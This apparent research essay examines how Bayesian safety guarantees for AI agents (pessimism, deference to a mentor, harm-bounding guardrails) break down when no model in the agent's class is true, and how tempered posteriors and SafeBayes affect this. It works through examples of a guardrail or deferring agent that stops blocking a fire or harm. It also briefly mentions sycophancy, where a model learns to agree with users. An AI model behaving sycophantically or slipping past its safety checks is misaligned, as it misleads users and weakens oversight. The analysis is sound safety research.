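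Something similar happens in the regression. The complicated models in the posterior have different coefficients, so they predict different values of y when the inputs are large, and averaging them gives a wide spread of predictions. At an easy point all the inputs are 0, so the coefficients make no difference and the averaged prediction is narrow. The mixture therefore mimics the varying noise that no single model in the class can represent, which reduces its log loss at the easy points by enough to outweigh a higher loss at the ordinary ones. Its squared error is still large because the individual models have the wrong coefficients, and so does their average.

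Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in the published version of their paper, call this hypercompression because the mixture compresses the data better than the best single model does. In information theory, a lower log loss means that a code can store the data in fewer bits. If the agent's beliefs were right, the probability that the mixture beats a model drawn from the prior by K or more units of log loss would be at most e^(−K). By about the 90th data point in one run, an event had occurred that had a probability below e^(−30), or less than one in ten trillion, under the agent's beliefs.

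Hypercompression requires a class in which some mixture of models is closer to the truth than any single model. Grünwald and van Ommen call this bad misspecification, and they call misspecification benign when mixing does not help. Misspecification is always benign in a convex class, which contains every mixture of its members. For independent flips, the class of all coins with a bias between 0.2 and 0.8 is convex, because averaging two coins' predictions gives the prediction of another coin in the range, but a class with only the 0.2 and 0.8 coins is not convex. Linear regression with bell-curve noise is not convex either, since an average of two bell curves can have two peaks. Making it convex would mean adding every mixture of any number of bell curves, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

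They do not prove that ordinary Bayes would fail forever in their regression. An experiment can only use finitely many inputs and data points, and in theirs the posterior always recovered eventually. They expect it would never recover with infinitely many inputs, because recovery took longer as they added inputs. Grünwald and Langford had already proved permanent failure for a more artificial classification problem. Convergence theorems exist for large classes of false models, including those in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006), but they need considerably stronger conditions than the corresponding theorems for a true model.

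The example may not resemble data that anyone would meet in practice, since Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose it to be difficult. When they added a little noise to the easy points, the effect shrank but did not disappear. One standard prior solved the problem until they increased the share of easy points. Several non-Bayesian methods for choosing a model, including common forms of cross-validation, also had serious trouble. Grünwald and van Ommen cite later work in which SafeBayes substantially outperformed ordinary Bayes on several real data sets, which suggests that the problem is not confined to simulations.

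### Failure with the truth in the prior's support

Bayesian learning can also fail when the prior does not exclude the truth. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) discusses priors whose support contains the truth, meaning that every neighborhood of the truth has positive prior probability. This is enough for the posterior to converge to the truth when there are finitely many possible outcomes, as with a coin or a die, but not always when there are infinitely many.

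One example is a die with infinitely many sides, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with an unknown probability. In 1963 Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighborhood of the true distribution, but whose posterior converges to a different distribution with probability 1. A neighborhood here contains all distributions that assign nearly the right probabilities to a given finite list of sides. Two distributions can be close in this sense and still have a large KL divergence, because they may disagree about the rare high numbers.

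Freedman's prior is contrived, but Diaconis and Freedman also found failures with priors that practicing statisticians had proposed. In one, the agent estimates the center of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape. For certain three-peaked distributions centered at 0, the agent's estimate from a large sample is close to some positive number γ about half the time and close to −γ the other half, whereas the sample average would be close to 0.

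This resembles the fair coin with two equally wrong models, and for a similar reason. With this prior, the estimate is nearly the same as if the agent had assumed a Cauchy distribution, which has long tails. The two best-fitting Cauchy curves are centered at γ and −γ and fit equally well. So although the prior allows for the true shape, the agent learns about the center much as if it had ruled that shape out.

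Grünwald and van Ommen point out that the Diaconis–Freedman examples depend on extremely small prior weight near the truth, as measured by KL divergence. A better prior fixes those failures, but the regression experiment still fails however much prior weight the KL-closest model has, as long as it is below 1.

Most of the safety proofs define realizability as the prior giving the truth positive weight, which also rules out the Diaconis–Freedman failures for independent data. Doob proved in 1948 that the posterior converges to the truth for all possible truths except a set with prior probability zero, and a hypothesis with positive weight cannot belong to that set. A hypothesis that is merely in the prior's support can, so Doob's theorem does not guarantee convergence when the truth is such a hypothesis.

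### When the closest model is good enough

Misspecification often does little harm. If log loss is all that matters, Grünwald and van Ommen themselves recommend ordinary Bayes, and hypercompression even helps.

The KL-closest model may also get the needed quantity right while getting others wrong. In the measurement example, the posterior centers on the true average even though the assumed variance is wrong, and it would do so even if the noise did not follow a bell curve. The wrong variance therefore does not harm the estimate of the average, and the sandwich formula can be used if an interval is also needed. In linear regression, the KL-closest model has the lowest squared error of any model in the class, so with enough data and a posterior that concentrates on this model, squared-error predictions will be as good as the class allows.

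Even an erratic posterior can be harmless if the competing models agree in practice. Yang and Zhu consider a perfectly fair weighing balance and two hypotheses, that it reads too low or too high by an unknown amount. The posterior probability of "too high" varies randomly from one large data set to another and never settles at one half. But the estimated error is close to zero under either hypothesis, so anyone who looks at its size will correctly conclude that the balance is accurate enough.

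Whether the closest model is good enough therefore depends on the question, and probabilities of rare events are especially hard to get right. In the regression experiment, the KL-closest model has the correct coefficients and the correct average squared error. But under that model, the noise at any data point has about a 0.16% probability of exceeding 0.5 in absolute value, while the true probability at the ordinary points is about 2.5%, roughly 16 times higher.

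## What happens to pessimism and deference under misspecification

A pessimistic agent avoids a danger only if some hypothesis in its plausible set includes that danger. If the class doesn't contain the true environment μ, the agent can end up with a few false hypotheses that agree with one another. Pessimism then doesn't change its choices, and it has no reason to ask its mentor.

### How the protection fails

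Cohen and Hutter use the fact that the inverse of μ's posterior weight is a martingale to bound the probability that μ leaves the plausible set. This bound doesn't cover false hypotheses, even the one closest to the truth. Suppose two models of the fair coin put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.7, and each starts with weight 1/2. The inverse weight of the 0.4 model, the closer of the two, starts at 2. Heads raises it to 2.75 and tails lowers it to 1.5, so after one flip it averages 2.125. With β = 0.999, the 0.4 model leaves the plausible set at some point in about one run in 12. If the coin landed heads 40% of the time, Doob's inequality would limit this to one run in 500.

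Losing μ also means that a policy's pessimistic value can be far above its true value, because the agent then takes the minimum over false environments only. While μ is plausible, the minimum includes it, so the pessimistic value can't exceed the true value even if every other plausible environment is badly wrong.

Deferral then fails as well. If the agent's own plan has a high value in all the remaining environments, the agent sees nothing to gain from asking. The imitator and Kosoy's agent likewise stop asking when their remaining hypotheses give them no reason to ask.

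### A machine that breaks on its 50th use

Suppose a workshop makes one part at each step. Making it by hand always earns a reward of 0.6. Making it with a machine earns 1 if the part is good and 0.2 if it is faulty, and 75% of the machine's parts are good, so the average reward is 0.8. The 50th use breaks the machine and starts a fire, after which every step gives a reward of 0.1 regardless of the action. The mentor knows this and, when asked, uses the machine until it has been used 49 times in total, then works by hand.

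The agent has two models of the workshop, with equal prior weights. Both are right about the pay for handwork and assume the machine's payoff odds are constant. In the good-machine model, 75% of the parts the machine makes are good. In the bad-machine model, only 25% are, so the machine pays 0.4 on average. The agent's mentor-models include the mentor's real policy, so only its beliefs about the environment are misspecified.

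With β = 0.999, both models are plausible at first. The machine's worst case is 0.4, so the agent works by hand. Sometimes the agent draws the good-machine model, in which the mentor would earn more than 0.6, and may then defer. Each good part the mentor makes with the machine triples the odds for the good-machine model, and each faulty part divides them by three. When good parts outnumber faulty ones by seven, the odds are 2,187 to 1 and the bad-machine model drops out of the plausible set. This takes 14 uses on average.

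The pessimistic value of using the machine is now 0.8. No mentor could earn more in either model, so the probability of deferral is exactly zero, and the agent starts using the machine at every step. A few faulty parts can bring the bad-machine model back for a while, and the agent then returns to handwork and starts asking again. But by the 49th use, good parts outnumber faulty ones by at least seven in 99.8% of runs, and in those runs the agent goes on to the 50th use.

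The agent has no evidence against its models before the fire. The good-machine model predicts the first 49 uses exactly as well as the true environment does. Both models rule out a reward of 0.1, but the agent first sees that reward after the fire.

Knowing the mentor's policy does not help either. The agent uses its mentor-models only to estimate how much the mentor would earn, and in the good-machine model a mentor who stops after 49 uses just gives up 0.2 per step. The agent's posterior over environments depends on observations and rewards, so it does not treat the mentor's refusal as a sign of danger. An imitator that kept the same mentor-model plausible would have stopped at 49 uses, because it could copy the refusal without knowing the reason.

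### Why raising β does not fix the blind spot

A higher β makes the agent slower to discard the bad-machine model. If 1−β is 10⁻⁶, good parts must outnumber bad ones by 13 before the agent discards the model, and it still breaks the machine in about 98% of runs. If 1−β is 10⁻¹², the required lead is 26, and the agent breaks the machine in about 41% of runs.

In the other 59% of runs, the agent permanently avoids the machine, but for the wrong reason. It is avoiding the risk of faulty parts, because the mentor stopped before providing enough evidence to rule out the bad-machine model. This protection disappears if the reward for handwork is 0.3 instead of 0.6. The machine then has a higher expected reward than handwork even under the bad-machine model, so the agent breaks it whatever β is. Raising β further has no effect once the plausible set contains the whole class.

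### Adding a model in which the machine can break

The workshop agent's class lacks the kind of copy that Cohen and Hutter's proof relies on. A copy of the good-machine model that pays 0 after the 50th use is not in the class, because its payoffs are not constant.

Suppose the designer adds that copy with a prior weight of 1% and divides the rest equally between the original two models. The copy and the good-machine model make identical predictions until the 50th use, so once the bad-machine model has faded, the copy has about 2% of the posterior. With β = 0.999, the copy is plausible and a 50th use has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent works by hand after 49 uses. With β = 0.95, the copy is not plausible and the agent breaks the machine. Pessimism now makes a difference because the class contains a model that predicts the breakage.

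The new class is still misspecified, since the reward after the fire is 0.1 and the copy predicts 0. A false hypothesis protects the agent because it is pessimistic enough about the right event. The Golden Handcuffs safety theorem does not need μ for the same reason.

In this example, the designer knew that the number was 50. A designer who didn't know the number would need a copy for every possible number of uses. If β were high enough to keep all of these copies plausible, the agent would never use the machine, because each use would be the first with that number.

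Under Ebtekar and Cohen's bound on repeated events, guaranteeing that the agent's own policy never makes the 50th use requires an L about 1,600 times as large as guaranteeing that it never makes the first. With an L that large, the agent's policy cannot make any of the first 50 uses, so the mentors make the first 49. If L is only 1,000 times as large, the theorem no longer rules out the agent's policy making the use that starts the fire.

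### Observed fit and untried actions

Even under realizability, good predictions about what has happened do not guarantee good predictions about actions nobody has tried. Cohen and Hutter prove that the plausible environments' predictions converge to the truth for any policy the agent follows with at least some fixed positive probability. For other policies, the plausible environments may disagree forever, and most of them may be wrong. The safety theorem still holds because the plausible environments probably include μ and its copy.

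A careful mentor can make the gap in the data permanent. A thousand identical workshops with the same mentor would produce data on 49,000 uses of the machine and no fires. The constant-payoff model would fit all this data very well, and the agent would be more confident than before.

An agent that learns from its own actions can also get stuck with a false belief. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies this using the Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept from economics. The best-fitting models are those with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, averaged over actions according to how often the agent takes them, so an action it never takes has no effect on which models fit best. An action is an equilibrium if the models that best fit its results also make it look like the best choice.

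For example, suppose route A succeeds 60% of the time and route B 80%, and the agent has two models. The first predicts 60% for A and 50% for B, and the second predicts 30% for A and 80% for B. If the agent always takes route A, the first model fits everything it sees and gives it no reason to try B. Neither model is true, but checking the routes one at a time would find a model that fits each route exactly.

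Xu and colleagues apply the idea to sycophancy in language models. A system that cannot distinguish approval from correctness may learn to agree with users, and the approval it then receives reinforces its mistaken belief. They argue that a system is guaranteed to be safe only if every action that could persist under its best-fitting beliefs is safe. This condition is useful for repeated behavior, but their framework assumes that each action always has the same distribution of results, so it does not cover a machine that wears out. The condition also applies only to long-run behavior, so it does not prevent a disaster caused by a single action.

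### Whether the closest theory can replace the true one

Bengio and colleagues suggest that when the data are independent and the true theory is missing from the class, the theories closest to it in KL divergence can take its place in their guardrail's convergence result. This is correct if the class is finite.

If one theory is closest in KL divergence, the original proof of the bound on harm shows only that the guardrail's estimate will eventually be at least as high as that theory's estimate, and the true probability of harm may be higher. KL divergence measures how well a theory predicts the observations, but Bengio and colleagues also allow cases in which the data never record whether harm occurred. In those cases, the theory that best predicts the data can still be badly wrong about harm.

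Suppose a warning light is red half the time. Theory 1 assigns a probability of 55% to a red light and 0.1% to harm from some action. Theory 2 assigns 60% and 30%. The action's true probability of harm is 20%, and the guardrail's limit is 5%.

Theory 2 starts with the larger product of posterior weight and harm probability, so the guardrail selects it and correctly blocks the action. But Theory 1 is closer to the truth about the light, and once the odds in its favor exceed 300 to 1, the guardrail selects it and allows the action. The expected log-odds reach that level after about 370 observations. After 1,000 observations, the guardrail allows the action in more than 99% of runs, so it is less safe than it was with less data.

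A tie between two theories causes a different failure. The posterior never settles on either one, as with the fair coin and its two equally wrong models. If an action is dangerous and only one theory predicts this, the guardrail will keep switching between blocking the action and allowing it.

The substitution works better when the data include harm. By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL divergence is D, the closest theory's probability for any event in a single observation is off by at most √(D/2). With D = 0.005, the theory can underestimate the overall frequency of harm by at most 5 percentage points.

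A small divergence limits a theory's error much less for rare actions than for common ones. If an action appears in one observation in a thousand, a theory with the same divergence could give it a 0.7% probability of harm when harm is certain. If an action never appears in the data, the divergence does not limit the error at all.

### Whether checking realizability is as hard as checking safety

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a 2026 draft that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against text written by language models, argues that the guardrail result has a circularity problem. To rely on the guarantee, designers would have to verify that the class contains a theory that models the world correctly in every detail relevant to harm. For a system that operates in open-ended domains, the draft claims, this amounts to verifying that its world model is adequate, which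 is the safety problem the guarantee was supposed to solve.

The proof is not circular, because knowing that some theory in the class is true is much less than knowing which one is. In the exploding-bandit experiment, the designers knew that the true list was one of 1,024, and that was enough for the theorem to bound the harm without identifying the list. But the draft is right about the practical difficulty in open-ended domains. In the workshop, 49 uses of the machine could not show whether the class contained the truth.

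One reply is that a safety argument may not need a complete theory of the world. Bengio and colleagues compare the partial theories they hope to use to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends a family of proposals in which a verifier checks an AI's outputs against a world model and a safety specification. It argues that the world model can also leave a great deal open, as long as it is sound, meaning that everything it claims is true. For instance, the model might claim only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees.

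In the workshop, a sound model could predict that the machine pays 0.8 on average for the first 49 uses and allow any outcome afterward. A model in which every step pays between 0.2 and 1 also sounds cautious, but it is false after the fire. Designers still have to assume something about the world, but they have to be right about much less of it. According to the post, any strategy for safe AI depends on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong.

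Another reply is that designers can test whether a model is adequate for a limited domain. The post's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its designers modelled the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. The post also suggests limiting how long a system runs before designers verify it again, and switching to a backup controller if the data stop matching the model.

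With a limit of 49 uses, the constant-payoff class would be adequate for the workshop, and 49 demonstrations would be good evidence for it. But the designer would have to realize that the number of uses matters, rather than the temperature or the time of day. A monitor alone would not prevent the fire, because the data would not deviate from the model until after the fire had started.

In their 2026 paper on a disinterested predictor, Bengio and colleagues respond to misspecification by narrowing their safety claim. They call a predictor honest if it reports its approximation of the Bayesian posterior without trying to influence what happens, and they accept that this posterior can be mistaken under misspecification. Their safety argument concerns predictors that would cause harm through many coordinated errors and excludes harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data. An honest predictor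 with the workshop agent's two models would assign the fire zero probability, so the workshop would still burn down.

When an assumption fails, the proof no longer applies, but the agent may still behave well. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* is correct that Bengio and colleagues' bound has no fallback for a class that is only approximately right. Yet the workshop agent with the added copy is safe at β = 0.999, even though its class does not contain the truth. The agent with 1−β = 10⁻¹² also avoids the fire in 59% of runs, but we can calculate that figure only because we know how the machine works.

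## Tempered posteriors and SafeBayes

Bayes' rule gives every observation full weight, which is right if one of the agent's models is true. If none is true, it can make the agent nearly certain of a poor model. A common remedy is to give each observation less weight. This can help an agent find its best model, but with any fixed reduction, a deferring agent still becomes overconfident, though it takes longer.

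### Raising the likelihood to a power

Suppose an agent has seen independent observations x₁, …, xₙ, and model θ has prior weight w(θ) and gives observation x the probability p_θ(x). In the tempered posterior, the weight of θ is proportional to

w(θ) × [p_θ(x₁) × … × p_θ(xₙ)]^η.

The power η is the learning rate. Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayes, and at η = 0 the agent never learns. In between, each observation moves the log-odds by η times the usual amount. After heads, heads, tails, heads, the agent in the first section gave the loaded coin a weight of 0.62. With η = 0.5, that weight would be 0.56.

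The likelihood is the exponential of minus the total log loss, so one can replace the log loss with a different loss. The result is a Gibbs posterior, in which the weight of θ is proportional to w(θ) exp(−η × total loss of θ). A Gibbs posterior is useful when only one quantity matters, because it requires a loss for that quantity but no model of the rest of the data.

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker argued in 2016 that decision theory supports this way of updating beliefs when the model may be wrong. Their argument does not determine the learning rate η. Wu and Martin (2020) explain in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* that doubling a loss does not change which parameter minimizes it, so the choice of loss cannot determine the learning rate.

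### When the closest model keeps its weight

Let q* be the KL-closest model in the class. Tempering works well if every other model q satisfies

E[ (q(x)/q*(x))^η ] ≤ 1,

where the average is over the true distribution of x. This is what de Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, call the central condition. If q* is true, the condition holds for every η up to 1. If q* is false, it can fail at η = 1 and hold at a smaller η. For a fair coin and models that put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.7, the average is ½(1.75^η + 0.5^η). This is 1.125 at η = 1 and drops to 1 at about η = 0.34.

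Wu and Martin describe an argument by Grünwald and van Ommen for why a small enough η helps. The argument constructs a new, imaginary model from each model q by multiplying the true probability of every outcome by (q/q*)^η. Under the central condition, these products add up to at most 1, so they can serve as probabilities. The new version of q* is the true distribution. Applying ordinary Bayes to the new models gives exactly the tempered posterior of the old ones, so the tempered agent learns as if its class contained the true distribution.

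This also restores the martingale step from the safety proofs, with q* in place of the truth. Under the central condition, the inverse of q*'s tempered weight cannot rise on average. In the previous section, the 0.4 model dropped out of a plausible set with β = 0.999 in about one run in 12. With any η up to 0.34, Doob's inequality limits this to at most one run in 500, the same bound that would hold if the 0.4 model were true.

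De Heide and colleagues also quote a theorem by Grünwald and Mehta on how quickly the posterior concentrates. If the central condition holds for some rate η̄, then for any smaller η the expected squared distance between q* and a model drawn from the tempered posterior is at most η/(η̄ − η) times a complexity term. For a large family of regression models with d parameters, that term is of order (d/n) ln n, as it would be if the model were true. De Heide and colleagues prove that the central condition holds for some η̄ in this family if the class contains the true average of y for every input and extreme values of y are exponentially rare, even if the model of the noise is otherwise badly wrong.

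In simple cases, one can calculate the right η. In the earlier measurement example, the model assumed a variance of 1 when the true variance was 9. If the measurements follow a bell curve, the central condition holds exactly when η is at most 1/9. At η = 1/9, the intervals become three times as wide and contain the true average 95% of the time. If the model overstates the variance, the limit on η is above 1. Some Bayesian neural networks also predict better with η above 1, which is called a cold posterior.

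No positive η satisfies the condition when two different models are tied. For a fair coin and two models that give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.6, the average is above 1 for every η > 0. The log-odds still follow a random walk, with steps η times as long. With η = 0.1, the agent is still unsure in about 74% of runs after 10,000 flips and in about 9% after a million.

### The SafeBayes algorithm

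The largest η that satisfies the central condition depends on the true distribution, which nobody knows. Grünwald proposed SafeBayes in 2012 as a way to choose η from the data. It works as follows:

1. Choose a grid of rates. Grünwald and van Ommen used 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8).
2. For each rate, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier observations.
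3. Imagine drawing a single model at random from that posterior and using it to predict the next observation. Add the expected log loss to the total for that rate.
4. Keep the rate with the smallest total. If several tie, keep the largest.

In step 3, the algorithm averages the models' losses, E[−ln q(x)]. Ordinary Bayesian methods average the models' predictions before taking the loss, −ln E[q(x)]. For example, suppose the 0.4 and 0.6 models of a fair coin have equal weight. Their averaged prediction is 0.5, which has a log loss of 0.693, while the average of their losses is 0.714. The average loss is never lower than the loss of the averaged prediction, and the two are equal only if all the models with any weight assign the same probability to the observation.

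Choosing η by scoring the averaged prediction does not work. When Grünwald and van Ommen tried it on their regression data, it favored rates close to 1, because the hypercompression described earlier gave the averaged prediction a very low log loss at those rates. A model drawn at random cannot benefit from hypercompression, since no single model has a lower expected log loss than q*. A low total loss in SafeBayes therefore means that most of the weight is on models that are good individually. In linear regression, those models also have low squared error.

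SafeBayes adds up the losses over the whole sequence because a posterior can look settled at any one moment. For example, when two models predict a fair coin equally well, the two scores differ noticeably only when the posterior odds between the models are close to even. The odds keep returning to near even as the data favor first one model and then the other. Grünwald and van Ommen argue informally that the total difference between the scores grows like √n. They prove that in a simplified setting, an agent that believes its own prior expects this total to grow far more slowly.

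Grünwald's 2012 theorem shows that SafeBayes concentrates on the best model if the likelihood ratio between any two models is bounded. The theorem applies to the average of all posteriors so far, not just the latest one. In regression with Gaussian noise, likelihood ratios are unbounded, so the evidence for SafeBayes there is experimental.

### Results on regression data

In the regression with easy points, SafeBayes usually chose η close to 0.4, just below the sharp rise in the difference between the two scores at around η = 0.5.

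Because the easy half of the data carried little information, a good method should need about twice as many points as it would with a correct model. SafeBayes needed about that many. It also quickly settled on the four inputs that mattered, and doubling the number of possible inputs hardly affected it. When the model was correct, SafeBayes was slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

Grünwald and van Ommen repeated the experiment with a single model that always used all 50 inputs. Choosing η by a standard Bayesian method again did very badly on the data with easy points, while SafeBayes did well. To their surprise, SafeBayes also beat ordinary Bayes when the model was correct. The true coefficients in that experiment were much smaller than the prior implied, so learning more slowly from the data helped. When they drew the true coefficients from the prior, ordinary Bayes was at least as good as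 any other method.

The gains on real data are much smaller than in the designed example. De Heide and colleagues used SafeBayes with the Bayesian lasso, a regression method that favors small coefficients. The mean squared error fell from 6.16 to 6.04 (about 2%) for daily maximum temperatures in Seattle, and from 1,201 to 1,142 (about 5%) for nitrogen dioxide in London. SafeBayes chose a learning rate below 1 both times, which suggests that ordinary Bayes learns somewhat too fast on some real data.

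SafeBayes is also slow, because it computes a new posterior for every learning rate and every observation. De Heide and colleagues think a faster version or an alternative is needed.

### How the rules for choosing η compare

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other rules for choosing η. Holmes and Walker's rule matches the information the tempered posterior gains from the data to the gain expected under ordinary Bayes if the model were true. The rule of Lyddon and colleagues matches the posterior's spread to that of a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to see how much an estimate varies. Syring and Martin's rule adjusts η until 95% credible regions from resampled data contain the original estimate 95% of the time.

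Wu and Martin measured how often the 95% regions contained the correct value. The table shows their results under the most severe misspecification in two of their experiments.

| Rule | Linear regression, 100 points | Linear regression, 400 points | Logistic regression, 100 points | Logistic regression, 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | 87% | 84% | 75% | 29% |
| Holmes and Walker | 80% | 81% | 73% | 23% |
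| Lyddon and colleagues | 38% | 69% | 73% | 24% |
| Syring and Martin | 98% | 95% | 74% | 24% |

In the linear regression, the noise depended on one of the inputs, but the model had constant noise. The estimates were still centered near the true coefficients, so only the width of the regions was wrong, and η can change the width. Syring and Martin's rule did best, as expected, since it was designed for this purpose. SafeBayes is designed for good prediction, so the test suits it less well. With milder misspecification, the rules differed much less.

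In the logistic regression, every rule failed, and more data made the results worse. The task was to estimate how much a medical measurement must improve before patients feel better. The model assumed the wrong shape for the relationship, so its estimate of this cutoff was wrong, and with more data the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. A smaller η could widen the intervals but could not center them on the correct value.

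A Gibbs posterior solved the problem by using a loss function instead of a model. The loss counts the patients whose reports a given cutoff predicts wrongly, and the true cutoff minimizes it on average. With 400 patients, the Gibbs posterior's intervals covered the true cutoff 96% of the time under Syring and Martin's rule for choosing η, and 62% of the time under SafeBayes. In this case, the choice of loss mattered more than the choice of η, though η still mattered.

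Statisticians have not settled on a rule since then. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) proposes another rule and repeats Wu and Martin's conclusion that no existing method works consistently under severe misspecification. *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026) proposes matching the posterior's variance to an estimate of how much the answer would vary between samples.

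*When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that a posterior predictive check, which compares the real data with data simulated from the posterior, cannot choose η in the standard linear model with Gaussian noise. If the noise variance is known, the check gives the same result for every η. If the variance is unknown and has a standard uninformative prior, the check selects the same η regardless of the data.

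### A deferring agent with two false models

Cohen and colleagues' imitator illustrates how tempering affects deferral. Suppose the mentor goes left or right with equal probability, and the imitator has two equally weighted models of the mentor, one that gives left a probability of 0.4 and one that gives it 0.7. While both models are plausible, the imitator goes left with probability 0.4, goes right with probability 0.3 and defers with the remaining 0.3. Neither model is true, but the imitator is still less likely than the mentor to take each action, as the safety argument requires.

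This protection ends when the imitator discards the 0.7 model. In a typical run with ordinary Bayes, the imitator gives the 0.4 model a probability of 99.9% after 100 demonstrations. With η = 0.1, that probability is only about 66% after 100 demonstrations, but it reaches 99.9% after 1,000, because ten demonstrations now count as one. If the imitator discards any model with a probability below one in a million, it stops asking after about 2,100 demonstrations, compared with 210 under ordinary Bayes. From then on, it goes right 60% of the time.

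SafeBayes would not even favor the slower rate here. Once the 0.4 model is ahead, any weight left on the 0.7 model makes a randomly drawn model worse on average. Over a long run, the total log loss from drawing a model for each prediction is higher than that from always using the 0.4 model, on average by about 3 units if η = 1 and about 9 units if η = 0.1. SafeBayes selects a rate that leads quickly to the best single model, but the imitator is safer if it keeps both models.

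Tempering also delays the guardrail's failure in the warning-light example from the previous section. With η = 0.1, the guardrail starts to allow the dangerous action after about 3,700 observations instead of 370.

In the workshop, tempering with η = 0.1 prevents the fire when β = 0.999. The good parts would have to outnumber the faulty ones by 63 before the agent discarded the bad-machine model, but the mentor stops after 49 uses. However, with only two models, tempering has the same effect and drawbacks as a much higher β.

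### Posteriors that stay uncertain

One way to prevent the eventual overconfidence is to reduce η as data accumulate. Miller and Dunson's *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (2015) gives a reason to do this. Their coarsened posterior does not assume that a model produced exactly the observed data, only that it produced data close to them. If KL divergence measures the closeness, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with

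η = a/(a + n),

where the designer chooses a according to how inaccurate the models might be. However large n becomes, the data never count for more than a observations.

With a = 10, the imitator's belief in the 0.4 model levels off at about 66%, so both models stay plausible and the imitator keeps asking. Coarsening also solves the problem of tied models, since the log-odds between them shrink toward zero. But it prevents the agent from becoming certain of a true model. If the mentor really goes left 40% of the time, belief in the correct model levels off at about 87%. The imitator would then defer forever, and the guarantee that deferrals become rare would fail.

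Predictively oriented posteriors avoid this trade-off in some cases. In *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) point out that tempered and Gibbs posteriors usually concentrate on one model, even if a mixture would predict much better. Their method chooses weights that minimize the loss of the averaged prediction plus a penalty for departing from the prior. The weights concentrate on the true model if there is one, and settle on the best mixture if a mixture predicts better than any single model.

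For the mentor who goes left half the time, the best mixture predicts left with probability 0.5 by giving weight 2/3 to the 0.4 model and 1/3 to the 0.7 model. Both models therefore stay plausible, and the imitator keeps deferring. If the mentor went left 40% of the time, the 0.7 model's weight would shrink toward zero and the imitator could stop deferring.

This works only when the models' errors partly cancel out. If the mentor went left 30% of the time, both models would overestimate that probability, the weights would concentrate on the 0.4 model, and deferral would end while the imitator was still wrong. In the workshop example, no mixture of the two models predicts a fire.

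The method is also awkward for an agent that learns continually, because it has no simple rule for updating the weights after a new observation. In general, the posterior does not have an explicit formula. In *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026) derive an approximation that a computer can evaluate directly, which allows many more sampling methods.

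### What tempering would need to protect an agent

The concentration theorem that de Heide and colleagues use assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution, but an agent's observations depend on the past and on its own actions. Some useful properties still hold without that assumption. For any sequence of observations, a tempered agent's total log loss exceeds that of a given model by at most ln(1/w)/η, where w is that model's prior weight. With η = 0.1, this is ten times the bound for ordinary Bayes.

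Cohen and Hutter's safety bound also holds under a tempered posterior if the true environment μ is in the class. This is because, for η up to 1, the inverse of μ's tempered weight does not rise on average, and the ratio between the weights of μ and its copy μ_E stays fixed until the event. The drawback of tempering as a precaution is that the agent will take longer to rule out false dangers.

Most research on tempering for agents that act concerns rewards. In *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2026), an agent repeatedly samples a reward model from a tempered posterior and takes the action with the highest expected reward under that model. With d unknown parameters and η proportional to 1/d, the agent's total regret after T steps grows no faster than d^(3/2) √T ln T. Without tempering, the bound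 grows exponentially with d.

Tempering improves this bound because the agent draws optimistic models often enough to keep exploring, but a cautious agent needs the opposite. The result also assumes the true reward parameter is in the class. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) calls the behavior of ordinary Thompson sampling under misspecification still "poorly understood" and begins with a choice between just two actions.

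None of these works proves a safety theorem for a tempered agent whose class leaves out the true environment. One possible theorem would adapt Cohen and Hutter's argument. Suppose a single false hypothesis ν* satisfied the central condition after every history and for every action, and the class also contained a copy of ν* whose rewards are 0 after the event. By the martingale argument, ν* and its copy would then stay plausible with high probability, and the agent would probably not cause the event.

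This condition is demanding for a single false hypothesis. In the earlier example with two routes, one model is exactly right about route A and the other about route B, so neither satisfies the condition for both actions at any positive η. In the workshop example, the good-machine model satisfies the condition for the first 49 uses, but the class does not contain the copy.

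## Guarantees that assume less than realizability

Tempering changes how an agent learns from false hypotheses. Researchers can also change the guarantee so that it doesn't require a complete and true hypothesis. Some use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Others rely on a mentor and a measure of similarity between situations, or judge danger by the agent's ideal beliefs instead of the true environment.

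### Comparing the agent with the best policy in its class

The simplest change is to compare the agent with the best member of its class, whether or not any member is true. Learning theorists call such a guarantee agnostic, and a standard algorithm called Hedge has one. The agent starts with a finite list of weighted policies. At every step, it follows a policy drawn at random according to the weights, finds out which policies were wrong, and multiplies their weights by a fixed factor below 1. With N policies and T steps, a suitable factor keeps the agent's expected number of mistakes within √(T ln N / 2) of the best policy's. For 1,024 policies and a million steps, this bound is about 1,860 extra mistakes.

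This guarantee does not require any of the policies to be right, but if the best one is wrong 1% of the time, the agent may make nearly 12,000 mistakes. That many mistakes might be acceptable in a spam filter, but the guarantee does not protect an agent that a single mistake can destroy.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. A partial hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions and leaves open which one applies. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) traces the idea to Levi, who used the term "credal set" for a closed, convex set of distributions that represents a belief, and to Walley, who built a general theory of imprecise probability around such sets. The agent can value a plan by its lower expectation, the lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set.

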